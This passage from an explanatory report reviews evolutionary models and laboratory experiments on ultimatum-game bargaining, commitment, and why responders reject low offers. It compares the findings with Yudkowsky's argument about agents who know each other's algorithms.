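The "more than half" figure comes from comparing a mutant's average payoff with $5. Suppose a fraction *a* of the players adapt and the others demand $5. A mutant that demands the whole $10 gets it from those who adapt and nothing from the others, so it averages 10*a* dollars, which is less than $5 only if *a* is below one half. A mutant that demands $9 fails if *a* is below 5/9, the same limit as for T9 when some Proposers yield and the rest always offer $5.

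In this model, rigid players keep the split equal, while adaptable players make it profitable to be greedy. When nobody is greedy, adaptable players do as well as fair, rigid ones, so the population is at most neutrally stable.

The result that only an equal split can last depends on letting players demand everything. Suppose instead that players can demand at most $9, as in the $10 game, and that two adaptable players split evenly. Then a population of 80% greedy players, who demand $9, and 20% adaptable players is also stable (an original calculation). Both kinds average $1.80, while a newcomer that demands $5 averages only $1 because it gets nothing from the greedy majority. The proportions match those in the commitment race model, where each player binds itself 80% of the time, but here they arise without anyone planning ahead.

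Uncertainty about the size of the pie makes flexibility more valuable. Two players who each insist on $5 get nothing if the pie is only $8, but an adaptable player facing one of them would settle for the remaining $3. Ellingsen found that when the size of the pie is uncertain enough, adaptable players and greedy obstinate ones coexist and bargaining sometimes fails. His explanation, in a 1995 version of the paper, is that "flexibility attracts greediness".

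### How an even split breaks down

Neutral stability doesn't determine what happens when mutants keep appearing. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 players who met at random for 50,000 periods. A player could demand any share of the pie from zero to all of it, in steps of one tenth, or use the adaptable strategy. Players occasionally copied a successful player's strategy, and each copy had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random strategy.

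Without the adaptable strategy, almost everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. Adding it made the population much less stable. In one typical run, the players split evenly for more than 20,000 periods. Shortly before period 20,000, a large share of them became adaptable, partly through drift and partly because a few players began demanding only a fifth of the pie, and adaptable players exploit such players better than fair ones do. The even splits continued because fair and adaptable players also split evenly with each other. Around period 23,000, mutation produced a few players who demanded everything. They did very well against the adaptable players and multiplied until both the adaptable and the fair players were gone. The greedy players then had only each other to bargain with, and average earnings fell almost to zero.

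The even split took almost 10,000 periods to return. Before then, populations formed in which some players demanded more than half and others demanded exactly what was left. Adaptable players do well there, but their return brought back the players who demand everything. The cycle ended only when fair obstinate players happened to take over after a breakdown.

Average payoffs also depended on whom players copied. In one set of 20 runs, players updated together every 50 periods, each copying the most successful of five randomly chosen players. They averaged the equivalent of $2.97 from a $10 pie, compared with $5 under an even split. When they copied the most successful player in the whole population instead, they averaged $4.60. This faster imitation left little time for adaptable players to accumulate unnoticed, and it ended breakdowns sooner.

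### Toughness that others can see

Players in Ellingsen's model recognise each other's strategies. This recognition matters even more in the ultimatum game, where the responder moves second. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that selection eliminates tough responders in this game if the proposer doesn't directly observe their commitment to rejecting low offers. When proposers can't tell responders apart, a tough responder receives the same offers as a soft one and loses money every time it refuses. In a two-stage game where both players make demands, tough behaviour survives, and the players may waste almost all of the surplus.

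Responders' minimum acceptable offers don't have to be visible all the time. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated a population whose members play both roles. Each member has a minimum acceptable offer, an offer it makes when it can't see the responder's minimum, and a limit on what it will offer to match a minimum it can see. The simulation varies the probability that proposers see the responder's minimum.

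If proposers never see a responder's minimum acceptable offer, minimums and offers stay low. As the probability of seeing it rises, minimums rise too. Offers to responders whose minimums are hidden then also rise, because those responders might refuse a low offer. A modest tendency for tougher responders to get better offers is enough to raise minimums and offers across the whole population.

If proposers always see a responder's minimum acceptable offer, responders end up with most of the pie and proposers evolve to offer whatever responders demand. This is T9 against a yielding Proposer, except that it evolves without anyone designing it. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real thresholds would rise above half, because the ultimatum game makes it easier for proposers to commit themselves than for responders, but they don't model this. They also treat visibility as given, although it would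 evolve too, because responders with high minimums want proposers to know them and those with low minimums would rather hide them.

### When people can bind themselves

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let people turn themselves into something like T9. The participants were 288 students in Jena, Germany, who divided €12 in whole euros. If bargaining failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each. The experiment had three versions, with 96 participants in each:

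- In the ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see.
- In the second version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer, and the responder couldn't lower it.
- In the third, both players bound themselves at the same time, and bargained after seeing each other's commitments.

If everyone is selfish, a responder who can commit should demand €10. The proposer would then offer €10 and keep €2, which is no worse than failing to agree. The prediction is the same when both can commit, because the proposer gains nothing by committing. He can wait to see what the responder has committed to demand and then match that demand.

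No responder committed to €10. The estimated average commitment was €6.45. The plain average was probably somewhat lower, because the statistical model treats a commitment of €6 as anything from €6 to €6.99. By the later rounds of the second version, about four in five responders committed to €5 or €6. In the third version nearly everyone did, including the proposers, whose last-round commitments were indistinguishable from the responders'.

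Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders who could commit used their power less aggressively than proposers did in the ordinary game. Those proposers offered 40% of the €12 on average and so kept about €7.20. But a proposer gets €2 even if bargaining fails, so keeping €7.20 is a gain of only €5.20, while a responder who gets €6 gains the full €6. Measured this way, responders who could commit took more of the available gains than proposers did in the ordinary game. Both gains are well below the €10 that theory predicts. The participants seem to have treated half of the €12 as the fair share, although dividing the gains equally would give the responder only €5.

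Being able to commit still helped responders. By the last rounds, they earned about €6, compared with about €3.60 in the ordinary game. Hardly any of this came from the proposers, whose earnings were not significantly different. Most of the gain came from avoiding failures. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely in the second version than in the ordinary game and 26 points more likely in the third, and in late rounds the players wasted almost nothing. (The paper's conclusion says that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but its payoff analysis finds no significant difference.)

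### Why responders stopped at half

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. A dislike of unequal outcomes could draw people towards an even split, but it doesn't explain why responders' commitments cluster around half much more tightly than proposers' offers do. Random error, with mistakes less likely when they lead to larger losses, fits the second version but wrongly predicts that responders in the third will commit to more than proposers.

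The other two explanations fit better. One is a model of reciprocity in which people value the other side's money positively if it has left them able to get more than €6, and negatively if it has left them with less. Suppose the weight on the other's money is 2/3 in either direction. A responder who is offered *x* euros, less than €6, accepts if

*x* − (2/3)(12 − *x*) ≥ −(2/3) · 2,

that is, if *x* is at least 4. (The right-hand side is negative because the proposer gets €2 if the responder refuses.) A proposer who faces a commitment to *c* euros, more than €6, gives in only if

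12 − *c* − (2/3)*c* ≥ 2,

that is, if *c* is at most 6, so he refuses every such demand. The same weight therefore accounts for both offers of about €4 in the ordinary game and commitments of €6.

The last explanation is a concern for equal opportunity. A commitment takes options away from the proposer, who otherwise has many more than the responder. On this account, people with more freedom of choice are willing to compensate those with less, and a moderate commitment makes the two sides more equal. After the game, participants took a test of moral reasoning. In the ordinary game, responders who relied more on ideas of equal rights also set higher minimums.

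If the reciprocity model is right, the responders were prudent to demand no more than half, because human proposers, unlike the program that gives T9 its $9, don't simply give in. The experiment can't confirm this for the harshest demand, because no responder made it.

### Delegates and half-hearted commitments

Two other experiments tested methods Schelling had suggested. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let players in an ultimatum game act through delegates. Responders got a smaller share when the proposer couldn't observe their delegate, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. Chlaß and Miettinen report that responders benefited when the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

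Proposers also got a larger share when they used a delegate, although not to commit themselves. So delegation has some effect that commitment theory doesn't cover, and success with a delegate isn't by itself evidence that the other side gave in to a commitment.

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose how firmly to bind themselves by announcing a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for accepting less. In the $10 game, a responder might announce a minimum of $6 and a penalty of $2. If the proposer then offered $3, accepting would still leave the responder $1 better off than refusing, so the commitment is only partly credible.

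Proposers were more likely to give in, and offered more, when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment fully credible. But fewer than 40% of responders chose such a penalty, and women and people who disliked inequality were especially likely to choose a weaker one. People may want a way out in case the other side doesn't give in, but T9 works against a yielding proposer only because it has no way out.

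### How often people accept low offers

Most experiments involve no commitment, and people still reject low offers. The acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). In its second study, 306 students in California each responded to 20 offers from a $10 pot, four each of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) reports similar rates for 403 students in Leuven who divided €10, but it did not test an offer of €4.

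The table compares both with Yudkowsky's gradual rule for accepting low offers.

| Offer | Accepted, California | Proposer's average, California | Accepted, Leuven | Accepted under the gradual rule | Proposer's average under the gradual rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 98% | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | not tested | 83.2% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 45% | 71.2% | $4.98 |
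| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 17% | 62.2% | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 11% | 55.2% | $4.97 |

In California, $5 was the most profitable offer for the Proposer, but only by 6 cents. Since 4% of students refused even $5, a $4 offer would have been more profitable if more than 80% had accepted it. The actual rate was 79%, well within sampling error of 80%.

The students also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Students who scored well accepted offers of every size more often. Yudkowsky estimates from a graph of their acceptance rates that a Proposer would earn an average of $4.95 by offering $5 and $5.52 by offering $4. A Proposer who knew it faced one of these students would therefore earn more on average by offering less than half.

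Acceptance rates also depend on how experimenters present the offer. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same pool saw only one offer, of $2, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the second study. At that rate the Proposer averages $4.35 instead of $2.16. Students in the second study saw the $2 offer among offers of $4 and $5, which may have made it look worse.

### Do people resemble agents who know each other's algorithms?

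Yudkowsky argues that people in these experiments behave much as rational agents would if they understood each other's algorithms. He grants that people don't have each other's code, but suggests that they may have a good sense of whom they are likely to meet, or that evolution produced something like the equilibrium between such agents and people now follow it by instinct.

The broad pattern supports Yudkowsky. Proposers don't gain by offering much less than half, and responders accept low offers more often when the proposer had no better offer available. But responders reject low offers far more often than deterrence requires. Yudkowsky notices this and suggests that they may be following a cruder rule, rejecting often enough that the proposer earns, on average, about as much as he offered them. The rule fits offers of $2 and $3 well, but proposers average 74 cents more than it predicts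 when they offer $4, and 80 cents more when they offer $1.

He also suggests that people reject harshly to make up for the "doves" among them. The California figures allow a rough check, which is this report's own calculation. Suppose that the 20% who accepted $1 would accept any offer. To make a $3 offer less profitable for the proposer than a $5 offer, the remaining 80% would have to accept $3 no more than 61% of the time. They accepted it about 31% of the time. For a $1 offer, the limit is about 42%, and by assumption they never accepted. Doves therefore explain only part of the harshness, unless people greatly overestimate how many doves there are or want a large margin of safety.

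Most individuals also don't seem to randomise as the gradual rule would. A 20% acceptance rate for $1 offers could mean that everyone accepts one time in five, or that a fifth of people always accept and the rest never do. The spread between individuals distinguishes these cases. Over four offers, the standard deviation of individual acceptance rates would be 0.20 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Calvillo and Burgeno report 0.38. At $3, the two predictions are 0.25 and 0.50, and the reported figure is 0.42. Most of the gradual slope therefore comes from differences in people's thresholds, and the population looks more like a mixture of T3, T4 and T5 than like copies of one randomising program. A proposer who can't tell responders apart faces the same odds of acceptance in both cases.

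In the Jena commitment experiment, agreement became much more common when the proposer could see the responder's minimum. This suggests that proposers in the ordinary game often guessed the minimum wrong, whereas agents who understood each other's algorithms would already have known it.

Calvillo and Burgeno cite experiments in which people rejected more unfair offers under time pressure or when drunk, and fewer after a ten-minute delay. A policy of refusing $2 to discourage such offers would be just as useful ten minutes later, so these results suggest that people reject offers more from anger than from calculation. But people accepted more unfair offers when researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a brain region involved in self-control, which conflicts with that explanation.

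### Spite, morality and mistakes

Using pooled data from many experiments, Akdeniz and van Veelen found that people refuse low offers more often than they accept them, and that more people set a minimum acceptable offer between 25% and 50% of the pie than below 25%. This counts against the simpler explanation that people are selfish but sometimes refuse $1 by mistake, since they lose little by it. If only error produced refusals, people would accept any positive offer at least half of the time, and the most common minimum would be zero. The findings also count against evolutionary models in which rejection always reduces fitness and survives only because mutation keeps reintroducing it.

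So people have some reason to reject. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine two possible motives in one model. One is spite, which here means a dislike of getting less than the other player. The other is a moral concern that makes people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Let *α* be the strength of spite and *κ*, between 0 and 1, the weight on the moral question. If each dollar counts equally, a responder in the $10 game accepts *y* dollars, up to $5, when

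(1 − *κ*)*y* ≥ *α*(10 − 2*y*).

The left side is the value of the money, and the right side is the pain of getting less than the proposer. The lowest acceptable offer is therefore

10*α*/(1 − *κ* + 2*α*).

This formula holds as long as the responder would offer at least that much as proposer. Without spite, the lowest acceptable offer is zero, however moral the responder is. If *α* is 0.5, it is $2.50 for someone with no moral concern and rises to about $3.13 if *κ* is 0.4. Moral concern raises the threshold because it reduces the weight on the money actually offered but not the weight on spite. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove more generally that spite is necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers in their model (unless *κ* is exactly 1), and that morality only amplifies its effect.

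They also used data from an earlier experiment to estimate what kinds of people reject offers. In a model with three types, two refuse some positive offers. In the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide the money, one of these two types gives nothing and the other gives away a substantial share. Both selfish and generous people can therefore have high rejection thresholds. The predicted thresholds are lower than those in other experiments, so the researchers treat the exercise as qualitative.

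Their model leaves out deterrence, so their theorem doesn't show that deterrence plays no part. The model's responders take the distribution of offers as given and never consider that a reputation or a readable disposition might change it. The model also omits reciprocity, so it can't explain why people excuse a proposer who had no choice. Akdeniz and van Veelen make the same objection to explanations based on a general dislike of inequality.

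Spite and Yudkowsky's explanation are compatible. A person may feel spite on seeing a $2 offer, and people may have come to feel it because being known to reject such offers is an advantage. Each refusal still costs money, but the disposition is beneficial overall if proposers can detect it often enough, which requires much less than reading an algorithm. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experimental evidence that people can predict with some success who will reject, even when they know nothing about the other person's past behaviour.
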